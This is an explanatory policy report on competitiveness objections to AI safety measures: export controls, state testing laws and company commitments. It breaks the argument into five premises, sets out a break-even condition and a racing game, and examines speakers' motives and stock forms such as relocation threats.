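# Competitiveness objections to AI safety measures: their forms, their premises and the evidence

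## What competitiveness objections are and where they are made

On 13 September 2026 a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to "keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

His reply is a short example of a competitiveness objection, the argument that a government or company should reject or weaken a safety measure because it benefits a rival that the measure does not bind. A safety measure is any rule, law or promise that aims to reduce harm from AI. The rival is usually China but may be another company.

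People who raise the objection often grant that the danger is real. On the same day, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepted the need for "some guardrails" and warned that losing the American edge over China would be a national security threat. His concern was about one side taking precautions that the other skips. Trump combined this objection with a different claim, that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". Someone could believe that claim without caring about China, or fear the technology and still refuse to slow down alone.

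In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and defines it as the view that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. He wrote the article to refute that view. Few politicians would endorse his version of the argument, and Johnson would not. Most people who make the objection want something milder, such as a narrower law, a voluntary scheme instead of a compulsory one, or a delay until the rival accepts the same terms.

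### Countries and companies as rivals

In Trump's answer the rival is a country. In other cases it is a company, as when a developer that holds a model back for another month of testing may lose customers to one that does not. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI developer Anthropic, mentions the two separately in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he argued that a coordinated slowdown could buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company can lose its commercial advantage while its country keeps the lead, as happens when customers move from one American developer to another.

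The economist Paul Krugman drew the same line between companies and countries in *Competitiveness* (Krugman 1994), long before anyone applied that word to AI. A corporation that cannot pay its workers, suppliers and bondholders closes, but countries "do not go out of business". Countries are also one another's customers, while Coca-Cola and Pepsi sell very little to each other. Krugman found that weaker domestic productivity growth accounted for 91 percent of the slowdown in the growth of American purchasing power per hour worked after 1973, and that foreign competition had little to do with it.

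Krugman's criticism only partly applies to the AI version of the argument. He allowed that countries always compete for status and power, and most speakers who name China have power in mind. Vice President JD Vance, for example, has worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes this remark to dispute it. Krugman's argument answers the claim that Americans grow poorer when Chinese models improve, but the claim that the Chinese government could use better AI to coerce other countries needs a separate answer.

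When a company loses ground to a competitor, the loss is easy to define and the company can fail, but most of the loss falls on its owners and staff. The public has little reason to care which American developer is ahead unless the one that gains is less careful. A national law can put every large American developer under the same rule, so that none of them profits by skipping precautions. Congress cannot do the same for what Chinese companies do in China, so a government facing a foreign rival needs either an agreement that both sides can verify or some way of holding the rival back.

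Speakers often slide from one kind of rival to the other. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, has warned that uncoordinated state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Meta has a commercial interest in lighter state laws whether or not the sentence about China is true. (Transformer, a publication on AI policy, has a connection worth knowing about as well: its main funder has close links with Anthropic, which often takes the other side in these disputes.)

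### Models, compute and the developers

The competition is over frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, to improve its outputs. Training and running models takes compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, is the best-known seller of those chips.

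Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it. This emphasis serves Anthropic's interests, since it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns to keep chips from them, but few people in the field would deny that chips matter a great deal. The law professors Arbel and Tokson put more weight on ideas. In September 2024 the American developer OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1.

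American companies make the strongest models of late 2026, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (through Google DeepMind). Microsoft, Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, also develop large models. The Chinese developers often named are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and the internet company Alibaba. The Chinese AI specialists have much less money. Transformer puts Zhipu's total fundraising, including its stock market listing, at around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

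Some developers sell access to a model and keep its weights secret. Others publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. Meta released its Llama models this way, and DeepSeek built some versions of R1 on Llama, so an American company's work became part of a Chinese company's product without theft or sale. Exchanges like this make it harder to treat the United States and China as two separate teams, and they come up in any argument about how much one side's restraint can help the other.

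### Three kinds of safety measure

Competitiveness objections turn up in three debates, each about a different kind of measure.

An export control is a legal limit on selling a technology abroad. The ones that matter most for AI cover advanced chips and the machines that make them, and the United States has aimed them at China since October 2022. They bar Nvidia, its American competitors and the makers of chip-making equipment from supplying Chinese buyers with products above a certain capability unless the government allows it. What the government allows has shifted between administrations. Export controls are safety measures only in a loose sense, since they do nothing to make any model behave better, but this report includes them because their supporters want to prevent the harm an authoritarian government could do with AI systems stronger than anyone else's. Chhabra (2025), testifying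 to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

A testing and disclosure law makes developers assess severe risks, publish their safety policies or report incidents. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, and the European Union's AI Act contains similar duties. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, four duties recur in all of them:

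- writing a safety framework, a document that sets out the risks and how the developer will handle them
- assessing each model for dangerous capabilities
- putting safeguards in place against the risks that the assessment turns up
- publishing the framework, usually with commercial secrets removed

Many of the nine also require developers to report serious incidents. The American laws are narrow. They apply only to developers above a threshold of training compute, cost or revenue, so they generally don't cover a start-up that adapts someone else's model. They also address only extreme harms: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes that an AI commits with little human control and, in most of the bills, loss of control over the AI. A harm counts as catastrophic only if it passes a threshold of deaths, set between 50 and 100 depending on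 the bill, or $1 billion in damage. European law also covers smaller models and harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

Company safety commitments are promises that developers make without a law requiring them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 AI companies signed a set of commitments that broadly resembles the state laws. It covers safety frameworks, risk assessments and safeguards, and addresses much the same harms, but leaves each company more room to decide the details. Such promises bind only the companies that make them and are enforced mostly by concern for reputation. Amodei's essay includes a newer, more demanding commitment by Anthropic to give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety promises and can report incidents. Amodei urged governments to impose the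 same duty on other frontier developers, which would turn the commitment into a law.

Some arrangements are more binding than a promise but less binding than a law. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, test their models before release. The agreements are voluntary, but a company might hesitate to withdraw because the federal government regulates it and it may want to sell to the government.

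The objections to these measures depend on whom each measure burdens. Testing laws and commitments burden a country's own developers, who must pay staff to run tests, perhaps release models later, and publish documents that competitors can read. An objector can argue that rivals do none of this. That argument does not work against chip controls, which are meant to burden the rival. An American developer that trains models on Nvidia chips loses nothing directly when Nvidia is barred from selling the same chips in China. If anything, it faces less competition for them.

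The competitiveness objection to export controls is that they backfire, pushing Chinese companies to build their own chips and costing American suppliers the Chinese market. Transformer reports that Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, an investor who served as the White House's lead adviser on AI, has similarly argued that it is better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have a strong reason to make its own. This objection rests on a prediction about how a rival will respond to pressure, so someone who accepts it could still support testing laws. Supporting export controls while opposing testing laws is at least as common. Anthropic supports restrictions of both kinds, opposing chip sales to China and favouring rules for developers at home.

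The two forms of the objection can overlap. Chip controls cost American chip sellers money, and those companies have a strong incentive to describe their lost sales as a national loss. Export controls can also apply to models. CSIS records that in June 2026 a federal directive blocked people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. Such a directive denies the rival a tool but also takes customers from the American developer, so both forms of the objection can be raised against it.

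### From trade and climate policy to AI

Competitiveness objections were raised against environmental rules long before they were raised against AI safety measures. By the early 1990s, as Krugman complained, politicians in the United States and Europe were blaming domestic troubles on a lack of national competitiveness, and environmental rules were among the suspected causes. Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues (1995), in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, described the conventional wisdom that rules raise costs, costs slow productivity, and factories move to countries with laxer standards. This was plausible because complying with federal environmental rules cost the United States more than $125 billion a year, but the studies they surveyed gave little support for large effects on competitiveness. However, NBER's *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness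 of U.S. Manufacturing* (2013) summarises later research which found that air-quality rules had cut productivity by about 4.8 percent at plants in counties that failed federal standards.

Climate negotiations produced the objections closest to today's. In July 1997 the U.S. Senate resolved in *S. Res. 98* (1997) that the United States should not sign any agreement limiting industrial countries' emissions unless it also bound developing countries, including China and India, within the same period. The resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. Bush (2001), in *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol*, opposed the treaty for both reasons, writing that it exempted "80 percent of the world" and would hurt the economy. Much of the current debate in Washington about AI repeats these arguments, though today's speakers mostly fear for military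 power rather than for jobs and trade, as the senators did.

Technology companies were using the argument before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Transformer dates American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in the field by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restrictions on uses such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. After 2022 there were far more measures to object to. In April 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, rejected a proposal to pause AI development for six months, saying it would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). In 2024 a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for told Californians that a state bill on safety testing would "let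 China take the lead on AI".

Abiri sees a comparable pattern in Beijing, where officials dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the final version of their 2023 rules for generative AI. He admits that the evidence about their motives is circumstantial, because the Chinese government deliberates in private.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, on the day Trump returned to office and revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required basic safety reporting from developers. Sacks took the Chinese model as proof that Trump was right to revoke the order. He said Biden's order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

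## The argument laid out premise by premise

Sacks complained that Biden's order had bound American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. He stated one part of a competitiveness objection and left the rest implicit. The full argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Cost: the measure materially slows or burdens the bound developer, meaning the company or companies that must follow it.
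2. Asymmetry: the rival carries no comparable burden.
3. Closeness: the lead, the distance in months between the two sides' best models, is small enough for the burden to change who is ahead, or by how much.
4. Stakes: losing the lead would be worse than the harm the measure would prevent.
5. Remedy: no other policy could make good the lost ground at an acceptable price.

Therefore the government or company should reject the measure or weaken it.

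Most of these premises have defenders on record. Abiri quotes OpenAI telling the White House in 2025 that state AI laws could bring "burdensome compliance requirements" and weaken national security, which is the cost premise. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, holds that Beijing uses state power to secure "as much asymmetry as possible" for Chinese companies. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, collected two more in *AI competition with China continues to heat up*. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, and Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, expected whoever has the best models and infrastructure to win "not just the AI race itself but the 21st century". Alperovitch also stressed compute, and Mahmood described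 how Chinese companies copy American models. Neither point is an argument against testing laws, so a person can hold these premises and draw different conclusions from them.

People who object to a rule tend to omit the remedy premise, perhaps because they have little reason to mention ways of living with the rule.

### Why the argument needs all five

Suppose a law makes American developers hold back each frontier model for three months of outside testing, while Chinese developers release theirs at once. The American lead is four months, and the best model gives its owner a real advantage in breaking into the other side's military networks. Losing that advantage would be worse than the accident the tests might catch, and nothing else the government could do would make up for the three-month delay. On those facts all five premises hold and the law is a bad idea, but it would not be if any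 one of the facts were different.

If American developers already test for three months voluntarily, the law adds paperwork but no delay. China is as close and as dangerous as before, but it gains nothing from the law because the cost premise is false.

If the delay is real but Chinese regulators impose the same one, both sides lose three months. The Americans are still four months ahead, so the asymmetry premise fails.

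If the Americans lead by four years, three months of testing still leaves them comfortably ahead, even though the burden is heavy and falls on them alone. The only premise that fails in this case is that the race is close.

Suppose the lead is four months again but only decides which country sells more office software, while the tests would stop the release of a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The stakes premise then fails, because the Americans would rather lose the sales than release the model. Arbel and Tokson say something similar about the real contest with China, which they think "isn't worth running".

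Finally, suppose the military advantage is restored and the government could pay for enough evaluators to finish the tests in two weeks. The objection is then correct that the law has a real problem, but the solution is to hire the evaluators and keep the law.

For chip export controls, the cost premise is about the sales that American chip makers lose, and the other premises stay much the same.

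### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri divides what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice into three assumptions, argues that all three must hold, and concludes that none does.

The assumption Abiri calls "durable lead" is that a short burst of speed, gained by dropping rules, becomes a lasting gap. Its supporters cite the enormous cost of the largest data centres, export controls on chips, and the trouble customers have in leaving a platform with a model built into it. Abiri answers that rivals catch up quickly. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and vote, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. He attributes the convergence to cheaper computation, published model weights and researchers who take what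 they know to new employers.

The "low drag" assumption, despite its name, is the claim that safety rules cause a lot of drag. Supporters say that compliance takes money away from research, that reviews delay releases, and that researchers and investors leave for places with fewer rules. Abiri replies that well-designed rules often speed companies up. Most of his evidence comes from other industries, such as cars, medicines and finance, and he accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive.

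The last premise, the assumption of net benefit, is that reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than hurried, lightly governed releases take away. Abiri tests it over three periods, looking at disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, biological weapons in the medium term, and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the long term. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people in the abilities that matter strategically.

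The best arguments for speed concern AGI, and Abiri takes up three of them. The first is that democracies should reach AGI first so that their values shape it, and the second is that researchers can only learn to control advanced systems by working with them. The third is the hardest to answer. A leader's advantages in capability compound, but its safety discoveries spread to everyone, so a country that slows down gives up its position for knowledge that its rivals get without slowing down.

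Abiri replies that early rules on nuclear and chemical weapons gave the countries that obeyed them a lasting advantage, citing the Chemical Weapons Convention. This is not very convincing, because the convention places the same duties on every country that joins it, so at most it illustrates what countries gain by restraining themselves together. His point that capabilities spread too is stronger. If a careless leader loses control of its model's weights, a hostile government can take and modify the model without having to build one.

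Abiri's three assumptions address the rival's own rules only under low drag, where he mentions that a security assessment under China's 2023 rules held back Ernie Bot, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, for roughly six months. Splitting the argument into five premises separates how much a rule burdens a developer from whether it burdens that developer more than its rival. These two premises need separate evidence, because even a very burdensome rule gives a rival no advantage if the rival bears an equal burden.

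Whether a lead would last is also a different question from whether the race is close, and the same figures can suggest both that the race is close and that a lead would not last. An objector could accept the Chatbot Arena figures and draw the opposite conclusion from Abiri's, that with a margin under 2 percent even a short delay could put China ahead. Abiri would have to answer that a few months in second place do little harm, since the United States could catch up as quickly as China did. That may well be true, but it is a claim about stakes, which figures on convergence cannot establish.

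The remedy premise has no counterpart in his list. He treats the choice as one between oversight and speed, and then argues that the two don't conflict. Someone who thinks they conflict even slightly will want to know whether the government could keep the oversight and make up the lost speed in some other way.

### The break-even condition

In 2023 Navigating AI Risks, a newsletter on AI governance, reduced the matter to two questions: whether regulation was desirable, given its effect on innovation, and whether the American lead over China was large enough to absorb that effect. It answered yes to both, largely because of the size of the lead, though it added that the United States would have many ways to stay ahead even if China came dangerously close. If those ways fall short and the risk from AI is serious, a government has to weigh that risk against the danger of losing the lead.

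Suppose a measure lowers the probability of a disaster by r, and the disaster would do an amount of harm A. The measure also raises the probability of losing the lead by q, and losing the lead would do an amount of harm B. On average the measure prevents harm of rA and causes harm of qB. The objection succeeds only if

qB > rA, which is the same as B/A > r/q.

Suppose the measure cuts the chance of the disaster from 3 percent to 2 percent, so r is 1 percentage point, and raises the chance of losing the lead from 10 percent to 10.2 percent, so q is 0.2 points. Then r/q is 5, and the objection holds only if B is more than five times A. If the disaster would kill a million people, losing the lead would have to be worse than five million deaths. If a clumsier measure made q 2 points, B would only have to be more than half of A. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the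 real ones, but the condition shows which quantities an objector has to address.

The cost, asymmetry and closeness premises together determine q. If any of them fails completely, q is zero and the objection fails however large B is. A speaker who describes only how terrible Chinese dominance would be has therefore given just one of the four numbers, B. People usually state the stakes premise as a comparison of A and B, as though both were certain. In the example above, the measure would be worth having even if B were four times as bad as A.

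A varies greatly between measures. The lowest threshold in the American laws and bills is 50 deaths. Military inferiority to a hostile power could easily be more than five times as bad as that, so for accidents near the threshold the dispute is about q and r. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race could make humanity lose control over its own future. It is hard to imagine a B five times worse than that. An objector who accepts that A is so large has to argue that the measure barely reduces the risk, or that it does far more damage to the lead than in the example.

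A disaster can also come from a rival's models, which helps the objector's case. If a law lowers the risk from American developers by 1.5 points but shifts business and talent to a careless rival, and that adds 0.5 points of risk, then r is 1 point rather than 1.5.

The government can also combine a measure with a remedy. Let A be 100 and B be 800, with r and q as in the first example. The measure then prevents harm worth 1 and causes harm worth 1.6, so the objection succeeds. But suppose the government could halve q at a cost of 0.1. The measure would then cause harm worth 0.8, and adding the cost of the remedy gives 0.9. This is less than 1, so the government should adopt both.

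The objector can reasonably reply that a government should adopt the remedy and drop the measure. Navigating AI Risks lists export controls, limits on investment and visa bans among the ways of holding on to a lead, and a government could use any of those without passing a testing law. The reply doesn't work for remedies that only undo the burden of the measure, such as extra evaluators, because they are useless without it. And if the general remedies, such as export controls, have few drawbacks, a government ought to adopt them anyway, and the wider lead that results makes the closeness premise harder to defend.

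The condition also takes the rival's behaviour as given, which may be a mistake. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines a more ambitious view, that a country should put speed first to reach AGI before its competitors. According to the paper, this view assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who gets that power, and that some other country is racing or soon will be. The last assumption is stronger than the asymmetry premise, because a rival that doesn't want to race still gains when only its competitor has to slow down.

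Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the choice as a game between two sides. In the version that favours racing, each side scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In their corrected version, they lower the score for both racing to 1, because of the added danger, and the lone racer's score to 3, because theft, copying or sabotage may prevent it from getting far enough ahead to dominate. With these scores, a side that expects the other to hold back gains nothing by racing.

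The correction is less decisive than it looks. In the revised game, racing still never scores worse than holding back, and it scores better (1 against 0) if the other side races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters, but their case against racing also depends on the claim that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. If they are right, dropping a safety measure to stay ahead could push the rival to speed up, and the government would lose some of the advantage it hoped to gain. But a rival could also see restraint as a chance to get ahead. Which response is more likely depends on the rival and can't be determined from the formula.

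### Four objections that sound similar

To tell whether an objection is about competitiveness, it helps to ask whether it would go away if the rival adopted the same measure. If it wouldn't, the speaker is making a different argument, and evidence about China is irrelevant to it.

A Chinese testing law would not reassure someone who thinks the risk isn't real, because to them it would only mean that two countries had a pointless rule. Trump's remark about critics "bringing up things that won't happen" is an objection of this kind. If it is right, r in the formula is zero, and the size of B hardly matters.

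A measure can also do more harm than good in a country with no rivals. A law that delayed useful medical software for years to prevent a trivial harm would be a bad law even there. Google told the White House in 2025 that policymakers had often ignored the harm misguided regulation can do to "innovation, national competitiveness, and scientific leadership". Only part of that complaint depends on having a rival, since a country that loses useful inventions is worse off with or without one.

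Another objection is that the wrong level of government is acting. Google and OpenAI have both objected to a patchwork of state AI laws, and Google asked for preemption, a federal law that stops states from making their own rules on a subject. Chinese testing laws would not solve this problem, but a single federal law with the same duties would, and anyone who objects only to the patchwork should welcome it. OpenAI instead proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, so it evidently wanted lighter duties as well as fewer sets of rules.

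The argument that rules favour incumbents almost reverses the competitiveness objection. It holds that large companies can afford lawyers and testing staff while small ones cannot, so a rule strengthens the large companies it binds. Critics sometimes also suspect regulatory capture, in which those companies shape the rules to their own advantage. Both arguments can be true of the same law, which might protect OpenAI from American start-ups while weakening it against DeepSeek. But they call for different changes. Exempting small developers, as the American state laws generally do, addresses the concern about incumbents but not the one about foreign rivals.

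### What motives can and cannot show

Critics of the competitiveness objection often reply that the people making it profit from it, and they have many examples to cite. According to a New Yorker story that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate appearance included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 a trade association whose members included Google, Amazon and Apple said that proposed antitrust bills would undermine American technology leadership.

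Defence money gave others a reason to repeat the argument. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which included many industry figures. In 2021 it warned that China would probably take the lead within a decade unless the United States acted, and asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI services to the military, also pressed for more spending. In those years Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million.

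After ChatGPT's release, the argument shifted towards safety rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often invoked rivalry between nations and that a number of senators then took up the link between unrestricted AI development and American values. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, the investor Marc Andreessen has said that officials in private meetings start out in favour of regulating AI, but when he brings up China, they decide that American companies need to succeed. The article also reports that Meta had put more than $85 million into the American Edge Project, whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation".

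OpenAI's 2025 comments to the White House mention China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. In August 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

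Safety advocates face the same charge. Transformer's history notes that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China. CSET alumni did much of the work on the chip controls. Stokel-Walker's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) observed that large American developers were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were cutting into their business, and critics had made similar accusations that September. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) suggests that Beijing is working through Senator Bernie Sanders, who has called for international cooperation on AI rules.

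A speaker's motive matters more when listeners have to trust a claim than when they can check it. Outsiders mostly have to trust a developer's estimate of what a law will cost it, because they can't see its schedules and accounts. Suppose a company would say that a law will cripple it 95 times in 100 if that were true, and 90 times in 100 if it were false. A listener who started at 50 percent should move to about 51 percent on hearing it. An engineer with nothing to gain might say the same thing 90 times in 100 if it were true and only 20 times if it were false, which should move the listener to about 82 percent. The company's motive makes its claim nearly useless as evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to think the law is harmless.

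Other premises depend little on anyone's word. The gap between two models on a public test doesn't change with who paid for the advertisement that mentions it, and anyone who reads Chinese can check China's regulations. Meta's funding of the American Edge Project is a good reason to check the group's claims about China, but not to assume they are false. Similarly, someone who warns about China and favours selling it chips may not believe his own warning, but it could still be right.

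Money affects how often people hear a claim. When one company funds an advocacy group, the advertisements and the group's press statements are closer to one source than to several, so a senator who hears the same warning from all of them has less independent evidence than it seems. The same is true of think tanks and fellowships on the safety side that share a funder.

Abiri rightly argues against the three assumptions before asking why people still believe them, because he cannot explain a mistake until he has shown that there is one. Company interest is part of his explanation, but he doubts that it accounts for policymakers who sincerely want security, and he suggests that people also tend to see contests as more zero-sum than they are. Transformer likewise allows that some who tell the race story believe it and have legitimate concerns.

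Testimony carries more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) describes an event at which Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". His company competes with the Chinese developers who would buy the chips. Lisa Su, who runs the American chipmaker AMD, disagreed with him about sales in general but said that her company's most advanced chips should be under export control. She may have conceded something the government would have insisted on anyway, but AMD loses sales to those controls, so her support for them is better evidence than his.

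## The recurring forms of the objection

Few speakers set out all five premises. Most use one of about eight stock arguments, each of which emphasises one premise and assumes the others. Once a listener recognises the argument, it is fairly easy to tell which premise it mainly relies on and what finding would refute it.

### Falling behind, changing nothing and helping the rival

The most common form is "we will be overtaken", the claim that the rival will pass us if we accept the measure. Sacks used it on 8 June 2026, when he warned that overregulation could lose the United States its lead over China, which he put at only six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). The argument depends mostly on the closeness premise, so it fails if the delay from the measure is much shorter than the lead.

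Five weeks later Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, reached the top of coding leaderboards within a day. Sacks said it showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy for the same event (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"*). The United States had no federal testing law at the time. A strong Chinese model is evidence that the race is close, but we can't infer the cause from it.

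Another form of the objection is that holding back achieves nothing, because someone else will build the same thing anyway. In May 2015, seven months before they helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman was arguing for starting a company, but people use the same reasoning against pauses and limits. It relies on the asymmetry premise, since it assumes that nothing will restrain the other developer. It fails if rivals respond to one developer's restraint by holding back too, or if none of them could build it for years. In terms of the break-even condition, a speaker who fears being overtaken thinks q is large, while one who expects someone else to build it thinks r is close to zero.

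A measure aimed at a rival can strengthen it. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, told reporters in Taipei that the chip controls had failed because they had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster. This is the most extreme form of the asymmetry premise, in which a burden on the rival becomes a benefit. It would be refuted if Chinese developers turned out to have less compute, including from home-made chips, than they would have had without the controls. Rohit Krishnan, an essayist who is generally wary of AI regulation, calls the case for selling China the best chips motivated reasoning in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He notes that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has named access to chips as his biggest barrier. Krishnan thinks the controls are probably good "even though it helps Huawei", the Chinese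 company that makes competing chips, so he accepts that the effect exists but doubts that it is large enough to matter.

### Developers and talent will move abroad

The relocation objection is that strict rules will push developers and engineers to countries with looser ones, so that the strict country loses the industry and gains no safety. In London on 24 May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating" (quoted in Fox Business, *OpenAI CEO Altman backtracks after threatening to exit Europe over overregulation concerns*). Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, said that lawmakers would not let anyone blackmail them. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).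 The technology site The Decoder (2023) wrote that he had only stated the obvious, and that OpenAI was never going to give up a market of more than 500 million people to Google.

The Act became law in 2024. In July 2025, OpenAI said in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it would sign the EU's code for complying with the Act, and that EU countries were among its top markets for subscribers. It opened an office in Madrid in June 2026 (Euronews, *OpenAI opens Madrid office to speed up ChatGPT expansion*, 2026). That October, it announced 200 new jobs and an applied AI laboratory at its EU headquarters in Dublin, on top of 250 jobs announced in July. It had just over 120 employees in Ireland at the time, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, new Applied AI Lab in Dublin*. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI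 lab* that other technology employers were cutting jobs in the city in the same period.

So the AI Act as passed did not drive OpenAI out of Europe. The case is weaker evidence about stricter laws, partly because the draft changed before it became law and nobody knows how OpenAI would have responded to the version Altman disliked. The Irish government also supported the Dublin investment. OpenAI does most of its frontier research in San Francisco, so little of it could have left Europe.

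Altman threatened to leave a market, which is different from moving a company. The AI Act applies to companies that sell in the EU, wherever they have their offices, so OpenAI could have escaped it only by giving up its European customers. The relocation argument comes from environmental regulation, where rules often bind a factory because of where it stands, and the owner can reopen it across a border and ship the goods back. The argument therefore assumes an asymmetry, that a developer can escape the burden by moving, which isn't true of most testing and disclosure laws.

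Scott Wiener, a California state senator, gave this answer in 2024 when OpenAI opposed SB 1047, his bill on safety testing. In a letter dated 21 August, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state "in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". Wiener called this a tired argument, in remarks to Fortune (2024), because the bill covered any company doing business in California. He also said the letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month, so Kwon's prediction was never tested. Even if engineers had left California for other states, the United States would not have lost them.

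Individual researchers can move more easily than companies can drop customers. Krishnan doubts that the brilliant 22-year-olds whom developers want to hire would welcome more compliance work. A reader with many friends in the field replied under his essay that most of them want to build AI with some care, and that many had chosen Anthropic, including people who had never followed the safety debate. Both claims are impressions from people who know researchers. If talent is the worry, visas matter more than testing rules. In an essay, the founder of Khosla Ventures warns against aggressive regulation and proposes a bill to bring in highly educated immigrants. A government could pass such a bill alongside any safety law.

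A rule that applied based on where people do the work, such as a state's licence requirement for training runs within its borders, would be much more open to this objection. The objection would also gain support if developers began moving their research teams, rather than their legal addresses, after a law took effect.

### Whoever leads sets the world's rules

Khosla's essay, written in the first years after ChatGPT's release, also contains a fuller version of an argument that many speakers only hint at. He writes that the country that leads in AI will be in the "commanding position for the global distribution of technology" and will spread its values along with the technology. On this view, a measure that makes the West lose its lead also makes it lose the power to decide how the world uses AI. Kwon's letter of August 2024 made the narrower claim that federal policies in place of state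 ones would help the United States lead on global standards.

This form of the objection relies on the stakes premise, because the speaker thinks a country that loses its lead also loses the power to make rules. It fails because leading developers already follow rules made by places that do not lead. The European Union has no developer that matches the best American or Chinese ones, yet it passed the AI Act and had independent experts draft a code covering safety, transparency and copyright, which came out on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Google and OpenAI said within weeks that they would sign. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act in another way.

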